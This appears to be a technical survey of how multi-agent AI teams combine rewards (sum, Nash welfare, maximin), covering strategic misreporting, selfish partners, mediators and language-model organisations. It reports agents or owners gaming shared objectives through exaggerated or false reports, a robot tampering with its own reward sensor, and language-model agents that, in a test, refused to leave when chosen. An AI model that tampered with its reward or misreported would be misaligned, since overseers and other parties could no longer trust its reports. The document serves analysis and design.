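Under the sum, agent 3 gains by exaggerating. If it multiplies its returns by 10, reporting 10, 40 and 50 for A, B and C, the total for C rises to 60, against 53 for B and 30 for A. The team then chooses C, and agent 3's true return rises from 1 to 5. Any factor above 3 makes the team choose C. If agents 1 and 2 also multiply their returns by 10, the team goes back to A, but agent 3 can then choose a larger factor.

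The same exaggeration hurts agent 3 under maximin. Agents 1 and 2 now appear worst off under B and C, so the team switches to A and agent 3's true return falls from 5 to 1. A member gains under maximin by understating its returns. If agent 1 understates its returns by a little more than 20%, the team moves from C to B, and if it reports less than a seventh of them, the team moves to A. Subtracting 7 from each of its returns also moves the team to A, whereas adding or subtracting a constant doesn't change the team's choice under the sum.

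Nash welfare still selects B in both cases because the product is scale-invariant, but a false fallback changes the result. If agent 3 claims that it could earn 3 outside the team, A appears to give it less than it would get by leaving, so the rule excludes A. The gains under B are (7, 6, 1), with a product of 42, and those under C are (5, 5, 2), with a product of 50. The team selects C, and agent 3 gets 5 instead of 4. Overclaiming is risky, though, because if agents 1 and 2 each claim a fallback of 6 at the same time, no policy gives every member more than its claimed fallback, and the rule can't select one.

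Agent 3 can also influence Nash welfare by misstating one return relative to the others, because scale invariance only protects against an agent multiplying all its returns by the same positive factor. If agent 3 reports 2 instead of 4 for policy B, B's product falls to 84 and C wins with 125.

### Who would misstate returns

An agent trained on a team objective doesn't try to increase its own share, so it has no reason to misstate its returns for that purpose, but the person or company it works for may well have one. *Automated Design of Affine Maximizer Mechanisms in Dynamic Settings* (2024) studies a mechanism that chooses a policy using the reward functions participants report, and assumes they will misreport whenever they think it will help. Stastny and colleagues tested algorithms on agents that separate companies might train. These algorithms assume that each player fully knows the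 other's rewards, so a company that misstated its rewards would lead the other side to compute the wrong cooperative policy.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, studied a case where several groups, such as departments of one company, share a language model. Each group supplies a reward model, a program that scores answers by how much the group would like them. The provider trains the language model to maximise the sum of the groups' expected rewards, weighted by group size, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

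Sun and colleagues require every group's rewards to be non-negative and normalised, so that they either add up to 1 across all answers or have a maximum of 1. Even so, a group that likes some answers more than others but gives every answer a positive reward can always gain by understating its reward for its least favourite answer, whatever the other groups report.

Under the utilitarian sum, a group can gain by exaggerating its preferences. Suppose there are two possible answers. Group 1 values them at 0.6 and 0.4, and group 2 at 0.3 and 0.7. The second answer has the higher total, 1.1 against 0.9, so with a small penalty the model nearly always gives it. If group 1 instead reports 1 and 0, the first answer has the higher reported total, 1.3 against 0.7, and the model switches to it. Group 1's true reward rises from about 0.4 to 0.6, while the true total falls from about 1.1 to 0.9. A group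 could also exaggerate its size.

Even if agent 3 reports honestly, maximizing the sum still selects C if a programmer records agent 3's deliveries in tenths of a parcel and everyone else's in whole parcels. Learned reward models are especially prone to such mismatches, because a model trained only to rank answers can produce scores on an arbitrary scale.

A different problem arises when a learner can influence its own reward signal. If a robot can trigger the sensor that counts its parcels, training may teach it to do so because the false count raises the team objective. Under the sum, a false parcel raises the objective by the same amount whichever robot registers it. Nash welfare gives the most weight to false parcels from robots with low returns, and maximin counts them only if they come from the worst-off robot. False counts can make the robot that a fair rule is supposed to protect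 look better off than it is.

### How much a misreport can gain

Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026), in *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, measured how much a voter can gain by misreporting under several rules. In their model, a group divides a budget between projects, and each voter reports which projects it approves of. A voter's utility is the share of the budget that goes to the projects it truly approves of. The incentive ratio is the largest factor by which a voter can multiply its utility by misreporting, so a ratio of 1 means that misreporting never helps. The ratio is 1 for the sum and 2 for Nash welfare. For leximin, it grows in proportion to the number of projects.

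One of their examples has seven voters and three projects. Two voters approve only *a*, three approve *a* and *b*, one approves *b* and *c*, and one approves only *c*. The voter who approves *b* and *c* can pretend to approve only *b*, leaving the last voter to secure funding for *c*. The table shows the result of each rule in this case.

| Rule | Honest shares for *a*, *b*, *c* | Voter's utility if honest | Voter's utility after hiding *c* |
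|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nash welfare | 0.67, 0.08, 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Leximin | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

The voter can't gain under the sum, but it also gets nothing. This is an instance of an earlier theorem, which Aziz and colleagues set out to get around. The theorem shows that no rule can make honesty always best, choose only Pareto-optimal divisions and give every voter a positive utility. The sum's perfect score also depends on the ballots, which let a voter approve a project or not, but not exaggerate how much it likes one. The sum loses this protection once members report amounts, as agent 3 did.

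The limit of 2 for Nash welfare also holds when voters report amounts, as long as their utilities are non-negative and concave, which includes the expected returns of a team that can mix policies. The proof uses proportional fairness. Let $\rho_j$ be agent *j*'s true return after agent *i*'s misreport divided by its return when everyone is honest. Under Nash welfare, these ratios can't add up to more than *n*. One agent's presence can reduce the product of the others' returns by at most a factor of *e*, about 2.72, whatever that agent reports. The other agents' ratios therefore have a product of at least 1/*e*, which puts a lower limit on their sum:

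$$\sum_{j \neq i} \rho_j \;\geq\; (n-1)\, e^{-1/(n-1)} \;>\; n-2$$

So $\rho_i$ must be less than 2. For a team of three, the same calculation limits the misreporting agent to 1.79 times its honest return.

The guarantee fails if the team can't mix policies. Suppose the only two policies give returns of (10, 1) and (1, 9). The products of these returns are 10 and 9, so Nash welfare selects the first policy. If agent 2 reports 0.5 instead of 1 for that policy, the policy's product falls to 5 and the team switches to the second, which raises agent 2's actual return from 1 to 9. If the team could mix the two policies, agent 2 would get about 4.9 by reporting honestly. No misreport could double that, because its return can't exceed 9.

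The guarantee doesn't cover false fallbacks either, because the theorem assumes each agent's zero is fixed. If ten identical robots divide the time on one machine, each gets 10% under Nash welfare. A robot that successfully claims a fallback worth 90% of the machine time gets 91%, because the rule gives it the 90% and divides the rest equally among all ten. A designer who uses Nash welfare should therefore worry much more about fallbacks than about units.

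Choosing a different alpha in the alpha-fairness family wouldn't help. Aziz and colleagues prove that any rule that adds up a strictly concave function of each utility has an incentive ratio of at least 2, which covers every alpha above zero. In their experiments on sampled ballots, some voter could gain by misreporting in almost every case under both Nash welfare and leximin. The gains were never substantial under Nash welfare but could be much larger under leximin.

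### Normalising and measuring returns

Normalising prevents a member from gaining by multiplying all its returns. One way to normalise is to divide each agent's returns by the highest it could get under any policy. This turns A into (1, 1, 0.2), B into (0.7, 0.6, 0.8) and C into (0.5, 0.5, 1). The sum still selects A, with 2.2 against 2.1 for B and 2 for C. But agent 3 can claim that it gets nothing under A, which lowers A's total to 2 and makes B the winner. The same misreport works for groups with reward models.

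Normalising also causes problems when everyone is honest. Maximin now selects B instead of C, because a return of 5 counts as a perfect result for agent 3 but only half of one for agent 1. Adding a fourth policy with returns of (18, 0, 0) shrinks agent 1's other normalised returns, so the sum switches from A to B even though the new policy comes last. For the two robots that could earn 1,000 and 1 from a machine, the normalised sum is the same whichever robot uses it. In the method of Sourbut and colleagues, the size of a utility function similarly depends on how much weight the designer gives to each outcome.

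A better remedy, where possible, is to measure the returns from outside. A warehouse can count every robot's parcels at the same door, which gives all the robots the same unit and the same zero. The designer can also estimate fallbacks by running each agent without the team, though this takes extra training. But outside measurement can't show how much an owner values a parcel compared with the electricity used to deliver it. The survey *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) described a case like this, where rewards are publicly known but preferences are partly unknown, as unexplored. It suggested asking agents about their preferences during learning.

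### Payments and withheld resources

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism makes honest reporting the best choice under the sum. It charges each member for the loss that its report causes the others. When everyone is honest, the team selects A and nobody pays. If agent 3 multiplies its returns by 10, the team selects C, and agents 1 and 2 get a total of 10 instead of 20. Agent 3 must pay the difference of 10 out of its return of 5, which leaves it with −5 instead of the 1 it would get by being honest.

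After such a payment, a member's result equals the team's total minus an amount it can't influence, so it does best when the total is highest. Sun and colleagues extend these payments to the training of language models, where the payments have to account for the penalty on changing the model. The payments don't make the outcome fair, since agent 3 still gets 1. They also require members, or their owners, to value money and returns in a common unit.

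*Automated Design of Affine Maximizer Mechanisms in Dynamic Settings* notes that suitable payments exist only for some ways of choosing a policy. Maximin isn't one of them. The price agent 3 pays for each policy must depend only on the other members' reports, because otherwise agent 3 could choose the report that made its preferred policy cheapest. Suppose the other two members report honestly, which fixes the prices. If agent 3's true returns are (1, 4, 5), maximin selects C, and agent 3 will report honestly only if C costs at most 4 more than A. If its true returns are (10, 40, 50), maximin selects A, and agent 3 will report honestly only if C costs at least 40 more than A. No prices satisfy both conditions.

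Nash welfare has the same problem. With true returns of (10, 40, 50), agent 3 should get B, so C must cost at least 10 more than B. With true returns of (0.1, 1, 2), it should get C, so C can cost at most 1 more.

Withholding resources can give agents a reason to report honestly under Nash welfare without using money, at least when the team is dividing goods. *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation* (Bei, Tao and colleagues, 2023) discusses the Partial Allocation mechanism, which starts from the division with the highest Nash welfare and then withholds part of each agent's share, depending on how much that agent's presence lowers the product of the others' returns. If each good has the same quality throughout, such as hours on a machine, no agent can gain by misstating its returns. Every agent keeps at least 1/*e*, or about 37%, of its original share.

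The mechanism can waste a lot of machine time. If two robots share one machine, Nash welfare gives each of them half the time. The mechanism withholds half of each share, so each robot gets a quarter and the machine is idle half the time. Even without the withholding, neither robot could have gained by lying about its returns, because their reports differ only in scale, which doesn't affect the Nash shares.

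Bei and colleagues also describe compromises between full truthfulness and full use of the resources. In one version, every agent gets at least about 61% of its share under Nash welfare, and misreporting can raise an agent's return by at most 41%, compared with up to 100% under Nash welfare alone.

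## How each rule fares against selfish partners and partners with another rule

A team member can exploit a shared objective without misstating anything, by leaving the work to its teammates. The risk is greatest when separate companies train the agents, because each company controls only some of them, and the others may be selfish or cooperate by a different rule. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) warns that selfish defectors can exploit agents that give up their own goals for the social good.

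### A partner that always defects

The prisoner's dilemma has four payoffs. A lone defector gets *T*, the temptation, and a lone cooperator gets *S*, the sucker's payoff. Both players get *R* if both cooperate and *P* if both defect. The payoffs rank T > R > P > S, and most authors also require 2R > T + S, so that mutual cooperation has the highest total.

Suppose the partner always defects, and the agent maximises an aggregate of both players' payoffs. If the agent cooperates, it gets S and the partner gets T. If it defects, both get P. The table shows when each aggregate makes the agent keep cooperating, with the payoffs listed in the order T, R, P, S.

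| Aggregate | Agent keeps cooperating if | Payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 | Payoffs 4, 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | T + S > 2P | Yes (5 against 2) | Yes (5 against 4) |
| Nash welfare | T × S > P² | No (0 against 1) | Tie (4 against 4) |
| Maximin | S > P, which is never true here | No (0 against 1) | No (1 against 2) |

Over 100 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that maximises the sum earns nothing against a partner that always defects, while the partner earns 500. A selfish partner has no reason to change, since cooperating would earn it only 3 per round instead of 5. The agent stops cooperating only if mutual defection gives a higher total than one-sided cooperation, as with payoffs of 5, 4, 3 and 0, where mutual defection totals 6 (2P) and one-sided cooperation totals 5 (T + S).

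Against a defector, an agent that maximises Nash welfare never cooperates when one that maximises the sum would defect. For a given total, two positive numbers have the largest product when they are equal, so if T + S is at most 2P, T × S is at most P². But a large temptation payoff can still make the agent exploitable. With T = 9, R = 6, P = 2 and S = 1, the product is 9 if the agent cooperates and 4 if it defects, so it cooperates and gets 1 instead of 2, while the defector gets 9.

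The constant added to keep returns positive also affects the result. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, adding more than 1/3 to every payoff makes the Nash agent cooperate with the defector. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the agent is indifferent when no constant is added, and any positive constant makes it cooperate. Setting the fallback at the mutual defection payoff protects the agent completely, because cooperating with a defector then pays it less than its fallback and the rule excludes that outcome.

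All three kinds of agent cooperate with a partner that cooperates. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, agents using Nash welfare or maximin also defect against a partner that defects, so they match their partner's choice without being programmed to retaliate. If such an agent can see its partner's choice before making its own, a selfish partner gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates.

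This protection is a drawback when both players are trained on the same fair rule. If both defect, one player switching to cooperation lowers both the product and the minimum from 1 to 0, so neither switches. Two agents that maximise the sum would leave mutual defection, because one agent's switch raises the total from 2 to 5.

In Chicken, S is larger than P, because swerving alone is better than crashing. If the partner always goes straight, swerving gives both drivers more than crashing, so all three rules make the agent swerve. If the earlier payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 are reassigned so that S is 2 and P is 1, the agent gets 2 and the partner gets 4. A selfish agent would also swerve. Only an agent willing to crash sometimes could deter the partner, and a crash lowers the sum, the product and the minimum in that round.

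Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, points out that no learning algorithm can reach a cooperative outcome with an opponent that always defects. Against such an opponent, a rule can only limit the agent's loss. Against a partner that learns, it also matters whether the rule makes defection profitable, as the utilitarian sum does.

### How much weight on the partner makes cooperation stable

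These agents count both players' payoffs equally. A designer can instead give the partner a smaller weight *a*, so that the agent maximises its own payoff plus *a* times the partner's. Mutual cooperation is then stable if an agent can't gain by defecting on a cooperator:

$$(1+a)R \geq T + aS, \qquad \text{or} \qquad a \geq \frac{T-R}{R-S}$$

Xu and colleagues, in the paper on altruism, derive the corresponding threshold for Nash welfare, where the agent adds logarithms of payoffs:

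$$a \geq \frac{\log T - \log R}{\log R - \log S}$$

With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the threshold is 0.5 for the sum and about 0.26 for Nash welfare. The formulas also apply to Chicken, where the earlier payoffs give thresholds of 1 and about 0.71. In a stag hunt, where defecting on a cooperator never raises a player's payoff, both thresholds are 0.

When defection is tempting and payoffs are positive, the Nash threshold is always lower than the threshold under the sum. The two weights are on different scales, so the lower threshold doesn't mean that Nash welfare requires less altruism. Under the sum, a weight of 0.5 means that a point for the partner always counts half as much as a point for the agent. Under Nash welfare, the value of a point depends on how much each player already has. With a weight of 0.26, the partner's point counts about a quarter as much as the agent's when both have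 the same payoff, but slightly more than the agent's when the agent has 4 and the partner has 1.

The Nash threshold also depends on the zero point. Adding 10 to every payoff raises it from 0.26 to 0.44, while the threshold for the sum stays at 0.5. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the formula is undefined because it includes the logarithm of 0. As S approaches 0, the threshold also approaches 0, since any positive weight is enough to stop an agent from leaving its partner with nothing.

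*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) uses a different scale. It measures the largest share of reward that each agent can keep for itself while all agents still prefer to cooperate. The rest goes to the other agents. For two players, keeping a share *s* is equivalent to a weight of (1 − s)/s, so the threshold weight of 0.5 corresponds to keeping two-thirds.

A weight that makes mutual cooperation stable may also make the agent cooperate with a defector. Under the sum, this happens when:

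$$S + aT > (1+a)P, \qquad \text{or} \qquad a > \frac{P-S}{T-P}$$

*Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) uses both of these cutoffs for the sum. Replacing the payoffs with their logarithms gives the cutoffs for Nash welfare. The second game in the table is the 5, 3, 1, 0 game with 1 added to every payoff.

| Payoffs | Aggregate | Mutual cooperation becomes stable at | Agent starts cooperating with a defector at |
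|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | Sum | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | Nash welfare | 0.26 | 1 |
| 6, 4, 2, 1 | Sum | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 6, 4, 2, 1 | Nash welfare | 0.29 | 0.63 |

In the 6, 4, 2, 1 game, a Nash agent with a weight of 0.5 cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors. No weight produces this behavior under the utilitarian sum. A designer who fears selfish partners therefore has a reason to use Nash welfare with a partial weight.

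The sum does allow such weights when the risk of being exploited, P − S, is larger than the temptation, T − R. With payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0, these weights run from 0.25 to 0.67. In that range, an agent's best choice depends on what it expects its partner to do. At a weight of 0.5, an agent that cooperates gains 1 if its partner cooperates and loses 0.5 if its partner defects, so it should cooperate if it thinks its partner's chance of cooperating is above one-third.

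Hashidate shows that when players don't know each other's weights, there can be one equilibrium where everyone cooperates and another where nobody does, under the same payoffs and the same accurate beliefs about those weights. A player that doubts its own beliefs enough may also stop cooperating, even if those beliefs are correct.

### Partners that cooperate by different rules

Two agents can fail to cooperate even if neither is selfish. Stastny and colleagues study bargaining problems, which they define as games with several Pareto-optimal equilibria over which the players have conflicting preferences. Their simplest example is an uneven version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to attend a concert together but disagree about which one. If both choose Bach, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2, and if they choose differently, both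 get 0.

Suppose one company trains player 1 on the sum and another trains player 2 on maximin. Player 1 goes to the Bach concert and player 2 to the Stravinsky concert, so both get 0, the worst outcome under either rule. Stastny and colleagues call this a normative disagreement.

Such disagreements don't arise in every game. If the two concerts give (3, 2) and (2, 3), and both players can see the same coin, every rule that treats players alike can accept a fair coin flip. If the choice is between (15, 10) and (1, 11), no such rule favours the second, which has a lower total and a lower minimum. The difficult cases are uneven games in which several outcomes are reasonable.

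Stastny and colleagues tested two learning methods in four repeated games. One method, a form of tit-for-tat, trains a cooperative policy on a chosen aggregate and also trains a policy to punish the partner when it appears to defect. The other, LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), uses no explicit aggregate, but each agent accounts for how its own learning will affect its partner's. Two of the games, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, have one obvious cooperative outcome. The other two were the uneven concert game and a new version of the Coin Game.

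In the new Coin Game, both players must reach a cooperation coin together to collect it. Always collecting this coin maximises the total reward but benefits one player more. A second coin, which only the player of its colour can collect, allows the disadvantaged player to catch up. Stastny and colleagues trained the tit-for-tat agents on either the sum or an inequity-averse aggregate, which subtracts a penalty for differences between the players' recent rewards. They didn't train agents on maximin or Nash welfare, so the experiments show what happens when partners follow different rules, but not how those two rules would perform.

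They then paired agents from separate training runs. In the games with one obvious cooperative outcome, these pairs typically cooperated. In the two bargaining games, pairs with the same aggregate did slightly worse than agents that had trained together, and pairs with different aggregates did much worse. LOLA agents also failed in the concert game, because separate runs had settled on different concerts.

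The table shows the results for tit-for-tat agents in the new Coin Game. A score of 0 means cooperation failed, and 1 means the pair did as well as possible by at least one of the two aggregates. Where there are two scores, the result depended on which player had which rule.

| Rules the two agents could follow | Score |
|---|---|
| Both the sum | 0.82 |
| Both inequity-averse | 0.95 |
| One the sum, the other inequity-averse | 0.12 or 0.92 |
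| One the sum, the other either rule | 0.69 or 0.85 |
| One inequity-averse, the other either rule | 0.91 or 0.95 |
| Both either rule | 0.91 |

The mismatch was harmful in only one of the two arrangements, probably because an inequity-averse agent on the disadvantaged side sometimes takes its own coin, which its partner treats as defection and punishes. An agent trained on the sum would leave that coin alone in the same position, giving its partner nothing to punish. Stastny and colleagues did observe agents punishing partners that were only following another impartial rule.

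The contrast may be sharper than it would be in practice, because the researchers discarded the runs of the concert game in which agents trained on the sum learned to coordinate on (2, 2) instead.

### Flexible agents and stubborn partners

Stastny and colleagues use the term "norm-adaptive" for the agents in the table that could follow either rule. Such an agent has a set of acceptable aggregates and starts with one of them. If its partner seems to be following a different aggregate from the set, the agent picks again at random. It punishes only behaviour that none of its aggregates would explain. In the concert game, pairs failed to coordinate only when their sets had no aggregate in common.

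However, a partner can exploit a flexible agent, because the agent ends up following whichever rule the partner insists on. In the concert game, two flexible agents are equally likely to settle on either concert, so they average (3, 1.5) once they agree. Against a flexible partner, player 1 can get 4 by insisting on the sum, and player 2 can get 2 by insisting on maximin. If both insist, both get 0. The companies' choice between flexible and stubborn agents is therefore a game of Chicken, in which each company wants the other to train the flexible agent.

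Stastny and colleagues prove that this trade-off is hard to avoid. They consider agents whose policies form an equilibrium when both follow the same rule, and assume that a mismatch leaves both players worse off than they could be. When two such agents follow different rules, neither can get more than the lower of its returns under the two rules. In the concert game, player 1 can get at most 2 and player 2 at most 1. A policy that does better against partners with other rules is no longer in equilibrium, so it can be exploited. If the agents don't try to coordinate, they can do much worse, because each may treat the other's behaviour as defection and punish it indefinitely.

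Baumann recommends partial cooperation and proportionate punishment for such cases. One proposal in the thesis is a graded tit-for-tat, in which an agent estimates how cooperative its partner is, from the partner's actions or its own rewards, and then cooperates to about the same degree or slightly more. Baumann leaves experiments with this method to future work. The estimate could also be wrong because, as Stastny and colleagues found, an agent with a different idea of fairness may look like a defector.

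*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) uses language models instead of agents trained from scratch. It gives them opposing ethical frameworks and has them share out resources where no division satisfies every welfare function. It argues that better training can't guarantee a consensus, because the conflict comes from combining the preferences.

In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), agents with either fair or aggressive objectives bargain over road space. When both were fair, they reached agreement in 99.3% or 100% of cases, depending on what they knew about traffic. They agreed less often when only one was fair. *Sharing the Road* (2026) adds that agents can agree and still get a poor result, because mutual concessions can leave some of the road unallocated. Aggressive agents can use the road more fully when they do agree. When only the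 agent for human-driven vehicles was fair, the agreement rate was 54.81% with knowledge of traffic and 70.37% without it.

### Whether selfish agents would accept a rule

If agents or their owners can leave, a rule works only if they choose to join. Maximizing the sum can give a member less than its fallback, so that it would do better to leave. This happened to the agents at the lever in Escape Room and to two of the four cells in the simulated factory.

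Maximin can drive away the strongest members instead. If agent 1 could earn 6 alone, it would reject policy C, which gives everyone 5. Nash welfare and maximin both avoid these problems if the designer applies them to each agent's gain over what it would get by leaving, provided those amounts are accurate and some policy gives every agent at least that much.

An agent that gains from joining the team may gain more by staying outside while the others cooperate. In Cleanup, an outsider could eat the apples that grow because the members clean. Ivanov and colleagues address this problem with a mediator, a program that acts for any agent that agrees to it. They illustrate it with a prisoner's dilemma in which T is 7, R is 2, P is 0 and S is −5. The mediator cooperates for both players if both commit to it, and defects for a player who commits alone. The table shows one player's payoffs.

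| Player's choice | Partner defects | Partner cooperates | Partner commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Cooperate | −5 | 2 | −5 |
| Commit | 0 | 7 | 2 |

Committing to the mediator is never worse than the alternatives, and it is the best choice if the partner also commits. This holds even though the mediator maximises a sum, because the sum includes only the payoffs of players that have committed. A defector therefore cannot exploit a lone committed player as it would an agent trained on both payoffs.

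For longer games, Ivanov and colleagues train the mediator and the agents together, with a separate mediator policy for each possible group of committed agents. A mediator trained only to maximise the group's total sometimes failed because agents did not commit. Some had goals that conflicted with the mediator's, and others could gain by exploiting the agents that had committed. Adding constraints that account for each agent's incentives addressed both problems. The mediator could also raise the total more when each commitment lasted for more steps.

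Earlier theoretical work showed that in symmetric games, a mediator can always achieve the highest total while making it an equilibrium for everyone to commit. For asymmetric games, Ivanov and colleagues have only experimental evidence. They call their mediator fair because each committed agent expects at least what it would get by acting alone. But this guarantee doesn't determine how to share the gains. In the concert game, (4, 1) and (2, 2) both give each player more than 0, so a mediator would still need a rule to choose between them.

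A mediator that encourages agents to join by punishing outsiders can hurt everyone. McAleer, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, propose one that instead tries to improve results for the agents that delegate to it without making any of them worse off. It greatly increased total welfare in their experiments, which included random games and a social dilemma for learning agents. When its model of what the agents wanted was wrong, performance fell only to the level without a mediator.

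Contracts can make the outcome with the largest total acceptable to every member by paying those who would otherwise lose. In Escape Room, if each of the two agents that escape pays 3, each of the three at the lever can receive 2. The returns become (7, 7, 1, 1, 1), so everyone does better than by doing nothing. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared contracts and mediators with repeated play and reputation systems, using language models as players. The models defected throughout in one-shot dilemmas, and contracts and mediators were the most effective remedies. *CoopEval* also proves that all four mechanisms can support any outcome that is better for every player than an equilibrium of the original game. Escape Room's largest total meets that condition only with the payments, since three agents lose without them.

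### Fair leaders and voluntary federations

*Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* applies maximin to selfish agents. Its mediator chooses which agent leads at each step but doesn't act for any of them. The other agents respond to the leader's action in a fixed way. The mediator records past rewards so it can give fair leaders the role again. This incentive to lead fairly disappears at the last step, so the mediator can also threaten to transfer reward between agents at the end of an episode.

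In the study's prisoner's dilemma, a leader that cooperates gets 2 and its follower gets 1, while a leader that defects gets 3 and its follower gets −2. Over a four-step episode, two players that take turns leading earn 6 each if they always cooperate and 2 each if they always defect. If one player always leads and defects, the other ends with −8. Across five runs, the mediator came close to the best possible minimum in this game and reached it in a version of Chicken, with both two and four players. It did better than fixed leaders, strict turns or voting.

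These are easy tests for maximin because the fair action also has the highest total. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation produces 3 per step and defection produces 1. In Chicken, the fair action produces 12 and the unfair one produces 9. The agents also can't refuse the mediator, so the study shows that selfish agents can learn to act fairly under its control, but not that they would accept the mediator if they had a choice.

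*Beyond Mandatory Federations* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) lets agents stay outside the federation. Each agent learns a policy to maximise its own return. The federation combines its members' policies into a shared policy meant to produce a high average reward, and trains a second policy meant to keep rewards equal. Only members adjust their own policies towards these two.

In three resource games, members earned more on average than outsiders, which gives agents a reason to join. But Dong and colleagues assigned half the agents to the federation at the start, so no agent chose whether to join. An earlier version with compulsory membership also produced a higher total than the federation with half the agents. The researchers leave free entry and exit to future work, along with a way to measure how far outsiders can exploit members.

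They also tested a version of the method with local groups and no central federation in Cleanup and Harvest. Agents trained on the minimum, or on the regularised maximin rule from the factory experiment, failed to learn efficient policies and produced less than agents trained with this version. The comparison of members with outsiders didn't include Cleanup, where staying outside would be most tempting.

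## Language-model teams and the agents outside the aggregate

A federation, like any team, can treat its members well and still harm agents outside it, because an aggregate combines only the returns of a fixed list of agents. The list matters especially for teams of language models, whose work can affect customers, rivals and bystanders who aren't on it.

### Who is on the list

Suppose the team with policies A (10, 10, 1), B (7, 6, 4) and C (5, 5, 5) shares a warehouse with agent 4, which belongs to another company. The team blocks agent 4's route under A and C, so agent 4 gets 0 under those policies and 6 under B. The table shows which policy each rule selects with and without agent 4 on the list.

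| Rule | Counting the three members | Counting all four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | A | B |
| Nash welfare | B | B |
| Maximin | C | B |

When only the members count, agent 4's returns can't affect any rule's choice. The sum selects A and maximin selects C, and agent 4 gets nothing either way. Maximin would still select C even if agent 4 lost a thousand points under it. Nash welfare selects B, which benefits agent 4, but it would still select B if B blocked agent 4's route.

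Concern for the worst-off member doesn't extend to outsiders. Suppose the team is following A and could take 100 from agent 4 to give agent 3 an extra 0.1. All three rules count this as an improvement. Nash welfare and maximin give the most weight to agent 3 because it is the poorest member, but none to agent 4, even if the loss leaves agent 4 far poorer than agent 3.

The objective gives the team a reason to spare agent 4 only if harming it would lower a member's return, for instance because agent 4 could block the team's route in response. A designer who wants to protect agent 4 more firmly can set a minimum for its return. A minimum of 5 would rule out A and C. The designer could instead include agent 4 in the aggregate, but the sum and maximin would then require its returns to be on the same scale as the members'. Maximin also stops being useful if agent 4 is always the worst off and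 the team can't help it, as with the robot that has a broken motor.

### One reward for an organisation of copies

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter language model trained to work as an organisation. One copy acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists, which are copies of the same model with different instructions. They share files and a message board, and work on tasks such as writing software or proving theorems.

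The team objective is a utilitarian sum. For each attempt at a task, Zarov and colleagues add up all the agents' rewards without discounting. In most tasks, they compare this total with those from other attempts at the same task. Every token (a word or part of a word) that any agent wrote then gets the same advantage. An agent whose work was useless therefore gets the same credit as the one that solved the problem.

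Despite this crude credit assignment, the organisations improved. Over 200 training steps, the average score of organisations and single agents on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. The share of teams in which a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate rose from 10% to nearly 60%.

Nash welfare and maximin would make little sense with these rewards. Each reward is attached to the action that triggered it, so if the chief executive submits a finished proof, the chief executive's return includes the whole reward. Specialists who worked on the proof may have returns of 0, which would make both the product and the minimum of the returns 0. Because the separate returns depend on who submitted the work, they don't measure who benefited from it.

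For some long tasks, such as trading, the training method is based on the expected logarithm of wealth. This resembles Nash welfare, but the logarithm applies to the whole organisation's wealth in each attempt. The logarithm discourages ruinous bets but doesn't depend on how members divide the gains.

### Stag hunts, shared pools and self-sacrifice

Zarov and colleagues also tested saved versions of the model, from training steps 50 to 200, in games where agents had separate stakes. The model hadn't trained on these games, so the results show how its behaviour carried over to new situations.

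In the stag hunt, eight agents each choose between stag and hare in each of three rounds. Hare always yields 4, while stag yields more, but only if at least six agents choose it. The share choosing stag fell from 98% to 56% over training, declining steadily after step 100. The number of successful hunts fell from 2.97 to 1.47 out of three.

The agents' written reasoning became more cautious but not more selfish. The share of agents that mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff rose from 84% at step 50 to at least 96% from step 150 onwards. Explicitly self-interested language appeared in 30% of cases at step 50 and 18% to 25% at steps 186 to 200. Every agent does better if all eight hunt stag than if all eight hunt hare, so the sum, Nash welfare and maximin all favour stag. The decline therefore looks like a failure of trust, which a different aggregate might not have prevented.

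Trust also seemed to matter in a public goods game, where agents decide how much of their money to contribute to the group. They contributed about half at step 50, 81% at step 100, 31% at step 150 and about half by the end. When agents could punish one another, they contributed between 94% and 97% throughout. In a fishing game, agents never exhausted the stock and requested between 1.00 and 1.06 times the sustainable quota.

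The allocation game is the most direct test of how agents treat outsiders. Eight agents form two teams, and each agent divides its points among keeping them, giving them to its own team, using them against the other team and adding them to a pool that benefits all eight agents.

Agents became less hostile towards the other team during training, but no more generous towards the whole group. The share of points they spent against the other team fell from 56% at step 50 to about 2% at steps 150 to 165, before rising to between 10% and 12% at steps 180 to 200. They kept many of the points they no longer spent this way, raising the share they kept from 20% to between 47% and 58%, and gave more to their own team. The pool never received more than 1% of the points.

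The self-sacrifice game puts eight crew members in an undersea habitat with enough air for only six. Two must leave and die, or the whole crew will run out of air. In all 270 runs up to step 190, enough agents left in time. Unnecessary deaths fell from 0.73 per run at step 50 to 0.20 at step 200. When the crew drew lots, 61% of the chosen agents complied at step 50, rising to a peak of 77% at step 170. But in 2 of the 30 runs at step 200, most of the chosen agents refused to leave, and the air ran out with six or seven still aboard.

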